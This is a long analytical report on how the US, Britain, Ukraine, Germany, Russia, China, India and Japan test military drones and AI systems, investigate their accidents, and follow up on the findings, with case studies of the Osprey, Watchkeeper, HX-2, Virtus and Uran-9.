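Investigators can check whether an error was mainly due to one person. They could put ten other trained operators at the patrol boat's controls and show them the fishing boat without telling them about the collision. If six of them press "pause" and expect the boat to stop, reprimanding the operator in the accident for doing the same will not prevent another collision.

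### Do lost small drones still count?

Before July 2025, a soldier who lost a small drone could face a formal investigation into who should pay for it, and the Army could dock their wages. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape* describes one model that led to so many investigations that soldiers preferred to leave it on a shelf. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum was meant to end this by classing drones of up to 55 pounds as consumable.

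That is a change to property accounting. Mishap classes depend on injury and cost, and neither Breaking Defense nor TWZ describes any change to accident reporting. A consumable drone that injures a soldier badly enough to miss work should therefore still lead to a mishap report. Naval Safety Command's *Class ‘A’* (2026) still counted unmanned aircraft a year after the memorandum. It lists 14 of the most serious naval aviation mishaps in the fiscal year to August 25, apparently two of them involving unmanned aircraft. But a Class A loss without casualties involves an expensive machine, so the count is a poor guide to mishaps with small drones.

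Most small drones were too cheap for their loss to reach a mishap class on cost alone. If a unit crashes 200 drones worth $2,000 each, it loses $400,000. A single accident of that cost would be a Class C mishap, but each separate crash falls far below the $25,000 minimum for Class D. The services can record cheaper accidents, but the property investigation may sometimes have been the only formal record of a loss. It was of little use for safety because its main purpose was to decide who should pay, and soldiers had every reason to say as little as possible.

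The memorandum relaxes airworthiness rules and orders that joint training standards be revised to exclude small drones. Units will therefore fly more drones with fewer checks, and they could mistake a fault that destroys one in twenty for normal losses. A unit could catch such a fault by recording the model, software version, weather and apparent cause of each loss, and by promising that nobody will have to pay for a lost drone.

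## Do lessons from one failure reach the next system?

Even when investigators explain an accident correctly, engineers can build the same fault into the next machine. The best-audited American case involves a manned aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, whose managers had left 28 known risks unresolved for a median of about nine years. Since 2022 the Pentagon has had a Joint Safety Council to follow up accidents, and since 2024 the services have recorded aviation accidents in a common format. But the council can't by itself make a programme change a design. Outsiders still learn about many faults in unmanned systems from auditors and leaks, and in 2026 the Pentagon gave senior officials polygraph tests to find out who was talking to reporters.

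### Where a finding gets lost

Suppose investigators conclude that the harbour patrol boat hit the fishing boat because operators expect "pause" to stop it. Several other people have to act on that conclusion, and most of them have never met the investigators.

Investigators first have to record the cause in a form that others can find. The Pentagon sorts human error with a standard list of codes, including one for inadequate controls and switches and another for automation that creates an unsafe situation. Either would fit the button. But an investigator could also choose "Procedure Not Followed Correctly", one of the three codes used most often for the worst aviation accidents of 2013 to 2018, according to the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020). An engineer who later searches for badly designed controls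 would miss an accident filed as an operator's mistake.

The full explanation may also stay in the confidential safety report, which a company building a different boat with a similar button will never see. The patrol boat's supplier may own the software and treat the logs as proprietary, so the Navy may have to pay the supplier to investigate its own product. The programme manager then needs money for the repair, perhaps from next year's budget, and may have changed jobs by the time the money arrives. If nobody has to answer the recommendation in writing, it can then lapse without anyone deciding to reject it.

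Even after a repair, somebody has to tell the office writing requirements for the next boat about the failure. This step is easy to skip because that office was not involved in the accident and has no particular reason to look into it.

### Nine years on the Osprey

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all use it, so a lesson from one service has to reach the other two. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan after a gear fractured, and all eight people aboard died. Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025) reports that the confidential safety investigation compared the fracture to seven earlier gear failures, going back to 2013. The Pentagon had reportedly received a warning about the problem in 2014.

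*Osprey Aircraft*, GAO testimony by Moldafsky (2026), reports that the office that manages the Osprey had assessed the risks of its gearbox before the crash but had not passed on the findings. The services therefore had less opportunity to change their training and guidance. They also held no joint conference on emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025.

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 79 assessments of risks in the aircraft and its systems since 2010. The program office had closed 45 of them. It had accepted another six, for general hazards such as bird strikes, for the life of the aircraft. The remaining 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for between six and 14 years. If each manager stays for three years, a risk that remains open for nine years spans the terms of three managers.

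Officials told the auditors that the engineering was difficult, funding priorities kept shifting, and the services struggled to spare aircraft for modification. These obstacles are real, and a gearbox takes much longer to replace than a line of code. But Moldafsky also found that nobody was clearly responsible for reviewing progress, which could just as easily delay a software repair. Follow-up may be worse for unmanned systems because there are no bereaved families to press for answers when a drone is lost.

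### What the accident records can show

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety reviewed more than 6,000 non-combat accidents from fiscal years 2013 to 2018, which killed 198 people, destroyed 157 aircraft and cost $9.41 billion. Leaders of the services' safety centres told the commission that the same kinds of accident happen year after year. They also said that Class C accidents may give the best warning of worse ones. But a specialist at one centre estimated that only three in ten Class C reports cited any human-factors code, compared with seven in ten Class A reports.

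Separate databases made patterns harder to see. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) found that the services' safety centres each did not collect between 10 and 17 of 35 agreed items in standard form. None sent the Pentagon's central staff data on the human factors behind accidents. If operators in three services had all misread the same kind of button, the central staff could not have spotted it from the data.

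The commission proposed a Joint Safety Council partly because an earlier body had become inactive. The Defense Safety Oversight Council, founded in 2003 to meet quarterly, did not meet from fiscal year 2010 until July 2018. Congress wrote the new council into law in December 2021. Defense One's *Can a New Aviation Safety Office Avoid Its Predecessors’ Mistakes?* (2022) dates the council's creation to June 28, 2022, two months after the legal deadline.

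Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Safety Council*, the council must set common data standards, create a repository for the whole department, and ensure that each service tracks the recommendations from its accident reports. Within a year of a service identifying a fix, the council must also check that the fix works. But the deputy defense secretary can overrule the council. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Defense Department Hosts First Joint Safety Council*, the council also reports to the oversight council that once went more than eight years without meeting.

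GAO's *National Guard Helicopters* (2023) looked at follow-up lower down and recommended that the Army National Guard track accident recommendations until somebody carries them out. Progress on these proposals has been uneven:

| Proposal | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accident data in every service | August 2018 | In use since April 2024 |
| Clear authority for central staff to analyse human factors | August 2018 | Still open in October 2025 |
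| A Joint Safety Council | December 2020 | Set up in June 2022 |
| Tracking of Army accident recommendations | March 2023 | In place by September 2025 |
| Review of safety staffing in Army Guard helicopter units | March 2023 | Open, with a study due by September 2028 |
| Five changes to Osprey safety management | December 2025 | All open in July 2026 |

The second proposal depends on a revised Pentagon instruction, which was due in December 2025. In May 2026, Semper Admin's online reference page, *DODI 6055.07*, still listed the 2011 version. The Army's tracking system is an improvement, but GAO closed the related recommendation after seeing screenshots and did not report how many accident recommendations the Army had carried out.

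Accident totals can't fill that gap. *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 54 Class A aviation mishaps across the armed forces in 2024 and 39 in 2025. If the underlying risk and the amount of flying were the same in both years, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (Walsh, 2026) then reports 16 for the Navy in fiscal year 2026, its most since 2014. The Pentagon set up a task force in January 2026 to look for causes that the services share.

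The totals are even less useful for unmanned aircraft. A table of accident rates in a letter from Warren to the Pentagon covers only manned aviation. Naval Safety Command includes unmanned aircraft in its charts, but they appear to account for six of the 108 Class A aviation mishaps it counts in the ten years to September 2025. Six accidents, probably involving several types of aircraft, are too few to reveal a pattern.

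### A database for military AI

A database of AI failures would therefore have to include near misses and minor faults. The Senate committee's draft defence act proposed a central one, but its value would depend on what people had to enter. For the invented collision, a useful entry might look like this:

| What to record | Patrol boat entry | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, patrol mode | Finds other boats with the same software |
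| Control at the time | Software steering, one operator watching six boats | Shows how much help the operator could give |
| Commands and displays | Operator pressed "pause", screen read "paused" | Explains why the operator expected a stop |
| Conditions | Dawn, mist, wooden boat 300 metres away | Lets testers repeat the encounter |
| Use without failure | 4,000 patrols on this version | Allows a failure rate |
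| Near misses | Eleven earlier presses that failed to stop a boat | Shows that the collision was not a freak event |
| Repair | New button, named engineer, date of sea trial | Shows whether anyone fixed it and checked |

The public alternatives record much less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that gathers press reports about AI incidents. Its entry on the 2025 boat accidents, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing*, has an AI-generated summary and labels for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI's task, but does not give the software version, the number of trials or any repair. It also attributes the support boat's capsizing to software glitches and omits the dock operator's mistaken message. The monitor is useful for finding news coverage,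 but this entry lacks the detail an engineer would need to correct a boat.

A second entry, OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, lists about 30 items. Nearly all are from a single week, and most repeat the same two investigations by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. One copy of the Reuters story is labeled "hazard" and another "incident". One article, about an Anduril demonstration in eastern Europe, reports no failure.

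Better labels would not fix the bias in a press database, because reporters hear about only some failures. Suppose a famous company's drones fail 100 times in 1,000 flights, and reporters learn of ten failures. A little-known rival's drones fail 100 times in 500 flights, and reporters learn of one. The database would show ten times as many failures for the famous company, although its rival's drones fail twice as often. An armed force would also look safer than it is if its members never talked to reporters.

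### Who can bring a fault into the open?

GAO has a legal right to see the Pentagon's records, including many secret ones. The Pentagon must tell Congress in writing what it has done about GAO's recommendations, but it doesn't have to carry them out. It agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations on the Osprey, but none was complete seven months later. Secrecy can also delay a warning. The public version of GAO's report on the Navy's unmanned systems came out more than a year after the secret one.

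The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents from contractors as well as officials, which helps when a supplier holds the logs. But the inspector general can only recommend fixes. The defense secretary can also block some inquiries on national security grounds, but must tell Congress why.

Congress has the most power, because it can issue subpoenas, change the law and withhold money. It often requests information before using these powers. In June 2024, seven months after the crash off Japan, lawmakers were still waiting for documents about the Osprey's gearboxes (Copp, 2024, *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) says Congress does not receive the confidential safety reports either.

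Warren and Senator Dan Sullivan won a partial remedy. A committee report attached to the 2026 defence act gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to hand over summaries of safety investigations from January 2022 to July 1, 2025, along with any corrective action. The summaries go to a Senate committee rather than to the engineers designing new boats. The July 2025 cut-off also probably excludes inquiries into that summer's unmanned-boat accidents.

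Public pressure can get a report released even when no law requires it. In May 2026, the Army finished its report on the January 2025 collision between one of its helicopters and an airliner near Washington. It released the report in October, with parts blacked out, after months of pressure from victims' families (Funk, 2026, *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision*).

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that auditors and lawmakers never thought to ask about. American law protects service members who report a danger to a member of Congress or an inspector general. They have much less protection if they go to a reporter, and none if they hand over classified material. The four sailors who warned about Anduril's boats did so in a routine official report, and their warnings later reached the press.

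Reporters can request records, but the department can withhold classified or privileged ones, so reporters rely heavily on people who are willing to talk. In 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers (Loving 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that the tests concerned leaks about weapons stockpiles and that those tested included some of the highest-ranking officials in the armed forces.

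A junior sailor who sees generals taking lie-detector tests has an obvious reason not to tell a reporter about a faulty boat, even though the hunt for leaks was not about safety faults. There is no good evidence yet that fewer such faults are reaching the press.

### Does publishing faults help the enemy?

Publicising a flaw can sometimes help an enemy exploit it before it is fixed. If the Navy announced that its patrol boat loses track of wooden vessels when mist cuts visibility below 300 metres, an enemy could send a wooden boat in the next mist, while a repair might take a year. A defence official gave a similar reason for taking down the Pentagon's test reports.

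Other faults are of little use to an enemy. Knowing that "pause" does not mean "stop" would help a fishing crew and the designers of other boats far more than it would help an attacker. An enemy may also discover a weakness first, as Russian jamming units presumably did with Anduril's Ghost drone. If an enemy could exploit a fault, the Pentagon could delay publication until the fault is fixed. It would also need to set a deadline for publication, or a programme could keep a fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

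The need to keep secrets from enemies also can't explain why Osprey crews did not receive findings about their own gearboxes, or justify poor sharing between government agencies. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA* reports that civil investigators partly blamed the collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, on military and civil aviation data being kept separately. A classified database could share lessons between programmes without making them public, but a spy who copied it would have a list of American weaknesses. The Pentagon would have to restrict access to the most sensitive entries while still letting an engineer find out that another programme had already had the same fault.

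Much of the information outsiders need to judge follow-up isn't sensitive. The Pentagon could publish how many safety recommendations each unmanned programme has received, how many it has completed and how long the rest have waited. GAO published similar figures for the Osprey without revealing weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

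## Do other countries do this differently?

Britain publishes more than the United States about why its drones crash, including what investigators want fixed. But it has no equivalent of the American operational test office, which must report to Congress. Ukrainian front-line units can find common faults within days of receiving a drone. Germany approved orders for attack drones after trials, and the public learned of the worst results through leaks. Russia and China publish so little that outsiders can't judge how well their testing works.

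| Country | Who tests | Who investigates accidents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Service test agencies, overseen by the operational test office | Separate safety and legal inquiries | Audits, some test findings and some legal reports |
| Britain | The services, government scientists and contractors | An inquiry ordered by a safety authority inside the ministry | Redacted inquiry reports with recommendations, but few test results |
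| Ukraine | Front-line units, after a short approval process | Mostly the units and the makers | Strike videos and company statements |
| Germany | The armed forces | Military flight-safety staff | Purchase decisions and leaked trial results |
| Russia | Defence ministry institutes and makers | The military | An occasional candid paper |
| China | Military institutes and makers | Unclear | Policy papers and journal articles |

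The last column can make the other two misleading. Britain seems to have had unusual trouble with one drone's software partly because it published the inquiries, and a country that publishes nothing may have lost more drones for the same reasons. But some of the differences are real. British investigators answer to a safety authority that American ones don't have, and Ukrainian soldiers talk directly to drone makers, which few other armies allow.

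### After the Nimrod fire

Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the 2006 Nimrod fire criticised the aircraft's safety case and reported that the Ministry of Defence had let budget cuts and repeated reorganisation weaken its oversight of airworthiness. He recommended an independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority on April 1, 2010. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), the regulator took over regulatory work from four other bodies, and it writes the rules, approves aircraft and audits the organisations that fly them.

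The regulator has been part of the Defence Safety Authority since 2015. After a serious accident, the authority's director general can order a service inquiry, whose purpose is to prevent a repeat. The panel for one 2017 drone crash consisted of a Royal Air Force squadron leader, an Army major and a Royal Navy chief petty officer. Specialist accident investigators advised them.

Unlike the United States, Britain publishes a redacted version of the safety inquiry itself, which lists each recommendation beside the organisation that should carry it out. An engineer at another company can therefore read what went wrong and what the panel wanted changed.

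The Defence Safety Authority's independence is limited because it belongs to the ministry whose accidents it investigates. Its aviation regulator had also approved the company that was flying several of the drones when they crashed. Under the instructions in the authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), a panel that finds a conflict of interest between itself and the director general must stop work and ask the director general for advice. It might then report to the ministry's top civil servant instead.

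### Five Watchkeeper crashes

Watchkeeper was a British Army surveillance drone with an 11-metre wingspan, built by a group of companies that Thales led. Its crew on the ground sent instructions, but only the onboard computer could move the flight controls. Five crashed between 2014 and 2018:

| Aircraft | Date and place | What went wrong | Time until the report was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | October 16, 2014, West Wales Airport | The computer wrongly sensed that it had landed | 22 months |
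| WK006 | November 2, 2015, Boscombe Down | The computer again sensed a false landing | 13 months |
| WK042 | February 3, 2017, off west Wales | Moisture in an airspeed sensor led to a stall | 26 months |
| WK043 | March 24, 2017, Cardigan Bay | The backup computer took over while in standby | 24 months |
| WK050 | June 13, 2018, near West Wales Airport | It did not complete an automatic go-around and hit a tree | 13 months |

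The first two crashes had closely related causes. Watchkeeper had a nosewheel switch, but used it only to stop the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground. To detect a landing, the software relied on altitude and acceleration data, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). In October 2014, it registered a landing while WK031 was still on final approach, and pitched the aircraft into the ground (Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*).

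The regulator issued a safety notice less than four months later. The warning reached the right organisation, but the fault remained in the software, and WK006 crashed nearly nine months after the notice. Both accidents also involved the "master override", a setting that lets a crew continue a landing the system would otherwise abort. The head of the safety authority, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, concluded that flying with the same landing logic still carried "an undefined safety risk". He also found that Thales's documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft.

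WK043 is the best-documented case because its inquiry traced the failure step by step, even though searchers never recovered the main wreckage. The aircraft's flight computer had two halves. Side A flew the aircraft while Side B ran in parallel as a backup, and a monitor was supposed to hand control to Side B if Side A failed. Each side received its commands through radio data links. If neither link to Side B connected before take-off, Side B never received the command to leave standby. The monitor could detect that Side B was running, but not which mode it was in.

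About twenty minutes after take-off, Side A failed, probably because of a faulty fuse or capacitor. The monitor then switched control to a computer that was not ready to fly the aircraft.

Losing the backup makes a total failure much more likely. Suppose Side A fails on one flight in 1,000. If Side B is as reliable as Side A and fails independently, both should fail together on one flight in a million. If Side B is stuck in standby on one flight in ten, the aircraft loses both on one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often. This calculation ignores Watchkeeper's further emergency mode, which did not save WK043.

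Technicians could have detected the problem from two fault codes, 644 and 649, that appeared in checks before the flight. Either code alone was harmless, but both together meant that Side B would stay in standby for the whole flight. Staff had reported the codes since 2013, and a maintenance procedure for them had existed since August of that year. Nobody used the procedure on the day of the crash, and staff at Thales and its maintenance company were surprised when the panel found it. In the six weeks before the crash, WK043 had flown at least 11 times with both codes. It landed safely each time because Side A had not failed, but those landings probably made the codes look less important.

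The ministry's safety work had focused on the reliability of individual units instead of how they interacted. The case therefore fits the definition of a foreseeable failure unusually well. The inquiry also criticised how much information crews had to handle. Watchkeeper's emergency and reference cards ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter. Janes quotes Lieutenant General Richard Felton, Garwood's successor, blaming both Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

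The reports on Watchkeeper crashes were slow to appear. *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) was published nine months after a second crash, which it might have helped others to understand. Investigators dated their report on WK042 April 2018, but the Ministry of Defence released it a year later, together with its *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019). WK050 crashed during that year. Before either report was released, The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) pointed out that Britain's civil investigators publish interim reports, and that Watchkeepers flew over the mainland as well as the sea.

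In July 2019, the ministry answered a freedom of information request about WK050 but withheld some of the information (Ministry of Defence, 2019). Thales told Forces News that it had already dealt with "the vast majority" of the recommendations from the Watchkeeper inquiries. Another Watchkeeper later came down in the sea off Cyprus. In November 2024, the government announced that it would retire Watchkeeper.

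### JSP 936 and dependable AI

Watchkeeper's computer followed instructions that programmers had written. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence added separate rules for software that learns from data, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Unlike America's Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 covers nearly all military AI, from target recognition to personnel software, so it would apply to the harbour patrol boat's steering even if the boat had no gun.

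The central idea is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the software is meant to work, such as a particular harbour in good visibility. The team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, test across the whole domain and at its edges, and show that the boat behaves safely outside it. Once the boat is in service, somebody must check that it is still operating within the domain. If the team changes the software, it must test old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a system fail at something it used to do correctly.

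These requirements would probably have led a careful team to test with a wooden boat in mist. They also cover harm from a vehicle that isn't attacking anything, which the American senior review might not consider. The ministry must not adopt an AI system if the uncertainty about it is too great.

The level of ethical risk determines who approves a project. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister, decides on the most serious cases, while individual services can approve minor ones. Projects that use AI in weapons get special attention. But the ministry bases the level of approval on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. WK043's backup computer would have looked like an excellent safeguard on that basis, so reviewers need evidence that a safeguard works before they use it to lower the risk rating.

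The rules also allow a team that can't comply to record the extra risk and plan how to comply later. Their cover note describes them as an "aiming point or ideal end state". This is realistic for a new field, but it means that "must" in the rules is not a strict requirement. The detailed guidance on assessing ethical risk is not public.

Seventeen defence organisations have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who signs a yearly statement on how the organisation follows the rules. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the first statements, describes the work as at "a formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem in every statement. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, so somebody else has to find the patrol boat's faults. The summary does not count the systems reviewed, tests failed or projects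 stopped, so it is hard to tell whether the rules have changed any particular system.

### Britain's plan for testing

The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, acknowledges the limits of British test ranges. Satellites can watch trials there, engineers cannot easily reproduce a modern enemy's jamming, and live tests of many connected systems will become too expensive. The ministry wants to move from testing performance to "coaching it" by combining simulation, range tests and data from exercises and operations, and by continuing to test throughout a system's life.

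This resembles the continuous testing that the Pentagon's guidebook recommends, and it would suit a drone whose software changes every week. But a tester who has spent a year helping a team improve its drone may be reluctant to fail it. Britain could guard against this by having different people run the final test, just as JSP 936 already requires separate data for checking AI models.

The UK plans to spend its drone money before much of the new testing is in place. The minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in *Defence* (Pollard, 2025) that the ministry wanted the main improvements in place by the early 2030s, and that future funding was still to be settled in a wider investment plan. Singsit (2026) reports in *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* that the plan allocated £5 billion to drones and autonomous systems over four years. A Ministry of Defence tender notice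 for future testing services gives an estimated start date of April 2033, three years after that period ends. Existing contracts, including QinetiQ's contract to run test ranges, cover testing until then, but they come from the system that the ministry considers too slow.

### Ukraine's short loop

Ukrainian crews often report faults directly to the company that made the drone. A crew might notice that its video always breaks up near one type of Russian jammer and send the recording to an engineer by phone. The engineer changes the radio's frequency, and the crew tries the new version a few days later. Units can also use points earned for strikes confirmed on video to choose drones from an online market run by Brave1, a government technology agency. A maker whose drones keep missing therefore loses customers even without an official report.

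This works well for frequent faults with visible effects, such as poor resistance to jamming, confusing controls and batteries that fail in the cold. It also tests drones against a real enemy trying to stop them, which no British or German range can match.

Rare faults are harder to detect. Suppose ten units each fly 50 drones of the same type a day. If one drone in five has a fault, every unit sees it about ten times a day, and crews will complain by evening. If one in 1,000 has a fault, it appears about every two days across all ten units, but each unit sees it only once in twenty days. The crew will probably blame jamming, especially if the drone falls behind Russian lines, where nobody can examine it. Only someone who combines the units' records could see the pattern.

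Strike videos add a bias, because drones that never leave the ground don't appear in them. A market based on successful strikes helps units find popular drones, but makers also need to know how many attempts failed and why. The feedback loop is also poor at finding faults that develop after a year in storage, or that endanger civilians whom the crew can't see. Some of these gaps would matter much more for a patrol boat that spends ten years working near ferries than for a drone that flies once over a battlefield.

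### Helsing and Stark

Two German companies have had their attack drones tested both in Ukraine and in peacetime trials, with very different results. Helsing makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres, and Stark makes Virtus. The available figures come from officials, companies and leaks:

| Drone | Trial | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtus | British exercise in Kenya, October 2025 | 0 hits in 2 attempts |
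| Virtus | German trial, October 2025 | 0 hits in 2 attempts |
| HX-2 | Ukrainian front line in Donbas | 5 hits in 14 |
| HX-2 and Virtus | German trials, reported December 2025 | Over 90%, number of attempts not given |
| HX-2 | Exercise in Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 hits in 17 |

The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reports that one of Stark's Virtus drones caught fire on impact in Kenya after a battery fault, while Helsing and another German company completed their demonstrations. In Germany, a Virtus veered off course and its wreckage fell into woodland. Stark said progress comes from "testing often, learning quickly", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Anduril defended its own crashes in much the same way.

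DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) reported within days that Germany still planned to spend about €300 million with each of Stark, Helsing and Rheinmetall on drones for a new German brigade in Lithuania. In December Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, said both HX-2 and Virtus had hit more than 90 per cent of their targets in recent tests, and that this was enough to start buying them (UNITED24 Media).

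If Virtus had already been 90 per cent accurate in October, the chance of four misses in a row would have been one in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Stark may have fixed a serious fault in the meantime, or the later trials may have been easier. We can't tell from Breuer's figure without knowing the number of flights, the weather and the amount of jamming. Starting to buy could still be reasonable if those details were favourable, but the public has not seen them.

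Helsing's problems arose in Ukraine. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* cites a Bloomberg report on trials by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, which specialises in unmanned aircraft. An internal German military presentation of November 20 recorded that several HX-2s had failed to take off. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some also lacked parts of their AI, including the software for finding targets and guiding the final approach. Results from incomplete drones are good evidence of what the soldiers had received, but say little about the finished design.

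Helsing disputes the reported pause in orders and says that Bloomberg relied on an unverified document. Militarnyi cites a report in the German newspaper *WELT* of a 35 per cent hit rate, which probably comes from the same data as the 5 hits in 14 that The Jerusalem Post attributes to Politico. Helsing replied that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2, that the unit which tested it had asked for over 1,000 more, and that trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya had produced hit rates close to 100 per cent. In a statement quoted by RBC-Ukraine, the company also said it expected good test results to carry over to the battlefield, even under jamming.

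The exercise in Lithuania supports the company to some extent. American soldiers used the HX-2 there under electronic interference, and Army Recognition counts 15 hits and two near-misses. If the drone had been equally likely to hit in Donbas and Lithuania, chance would produce a gap this large in Lithuania's favour only about three times in 1,000. Something else probably changed, such as the drone's software, the crews' experience or the strength of the enemy's defences. We can't tell which from an exercise, because Russian troops were not trying to stop these drones.

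Buyers drew different conclusions. Army Recognition links to a report that Germany had approved €540 million for drones from Helsing and Stark, while razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reported that Ukrainian orders were still suspended. Helsing contradicts this, saying that demand continues, and outsiders have no official order book to check. The German parliament's budget committee must approve military contracts above €25 million, but its approval does not make the trial data public, so it is much harder for the public to follow the reasons for a purchase than the decision itself.

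### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia provides one detailed example because a military researcher spoke openly about trials of the Uran-9 in Syria. The Uran-9 is a radio-controlled tracked robot of about ten tonnes, armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and missiles. Andrei Anisimov, of the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, described the results at a 2018 conference in St Petersburg.

The operator lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings, the link worked only to about 300 to 500 metres, instead of the planned several kilometres. The cannon fired late six times and failed once. The robot's sensors did not reliably find targets at the expected distance, and it could not shoot accurately while moving.

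Buildings block radio signals, so the lost links were foreseeable, and a trial in any Russian village could have exposed the problem. Anisimov did not give the total operating time, so failure rates can't be calculated from his counts, but losing the link twice, for up to an hour and a half, is serious for an armed robot over any reasonable operating time. He doubted that such robots could carry out ordinary combat tasks within the next ten to fifteen years.

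Russian media nevertheless reported in early 2019 that the army had accepted Uran-9 for service, and it appeared in the large Zapad exercise in 2021. The maker said it had corrected the faults, but no comparable test figures have followed, so the claim is impossible to check. The case suggests that Russian institutes can investigate failures competently and report them to other specialists. It does not show how often the army listens to them, and the lack of public information from Russia about later robots is not evidence that they work.

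### What China publishes

Chinese military writers discuss the same difficulties as American testers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. The Chinese writers worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI whose decisions they did not understand. Some feared that a system trained in peacetime would fail when an enemy behaved unexpectedly.

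These articles are useful evidence that Chinese specialists recognise the problems, but weaker evidence about the equipment, since a researcher who wants money for better tests has a reason to stress how bad the present ones are. China does not publish regular operational test findings or accident inquiries for its unmanned systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether a failed trial led to a redesign or was ignored.

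China's official papers on military AI deal with principles. In 2021 China told a United Nations weapons conference that countries should keep military AI under human control. A 2022 Chinese paper listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover very little, because it would exclude any weapon with a working off switch. The paper does not explain how Chinese testers would check that an off switch works under jamming.

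### India and Japan

India's armed forces released a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024, which they developed with the country's defence research organisation. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework gives developers and evaluators common criteria, but India does not appear to have published an evaluation of a particular weapon. It is therefore unclear who can reject a system that meets only four of the five principles.

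In June 2025 Japan's defence procurement agency issued guidelines for researching and developing equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort each project by risk, based partly on how much the AI affects the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a technical review, which covers matters such as reliability, safety and whether operators can understand the system.

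Japan's guidelines apply during research and development, so reviewers could ask what "pause" does on the harbour patrol boat before anyone builds the control panel. Japan has not yet published results showing how often its reviewers ask such questions.
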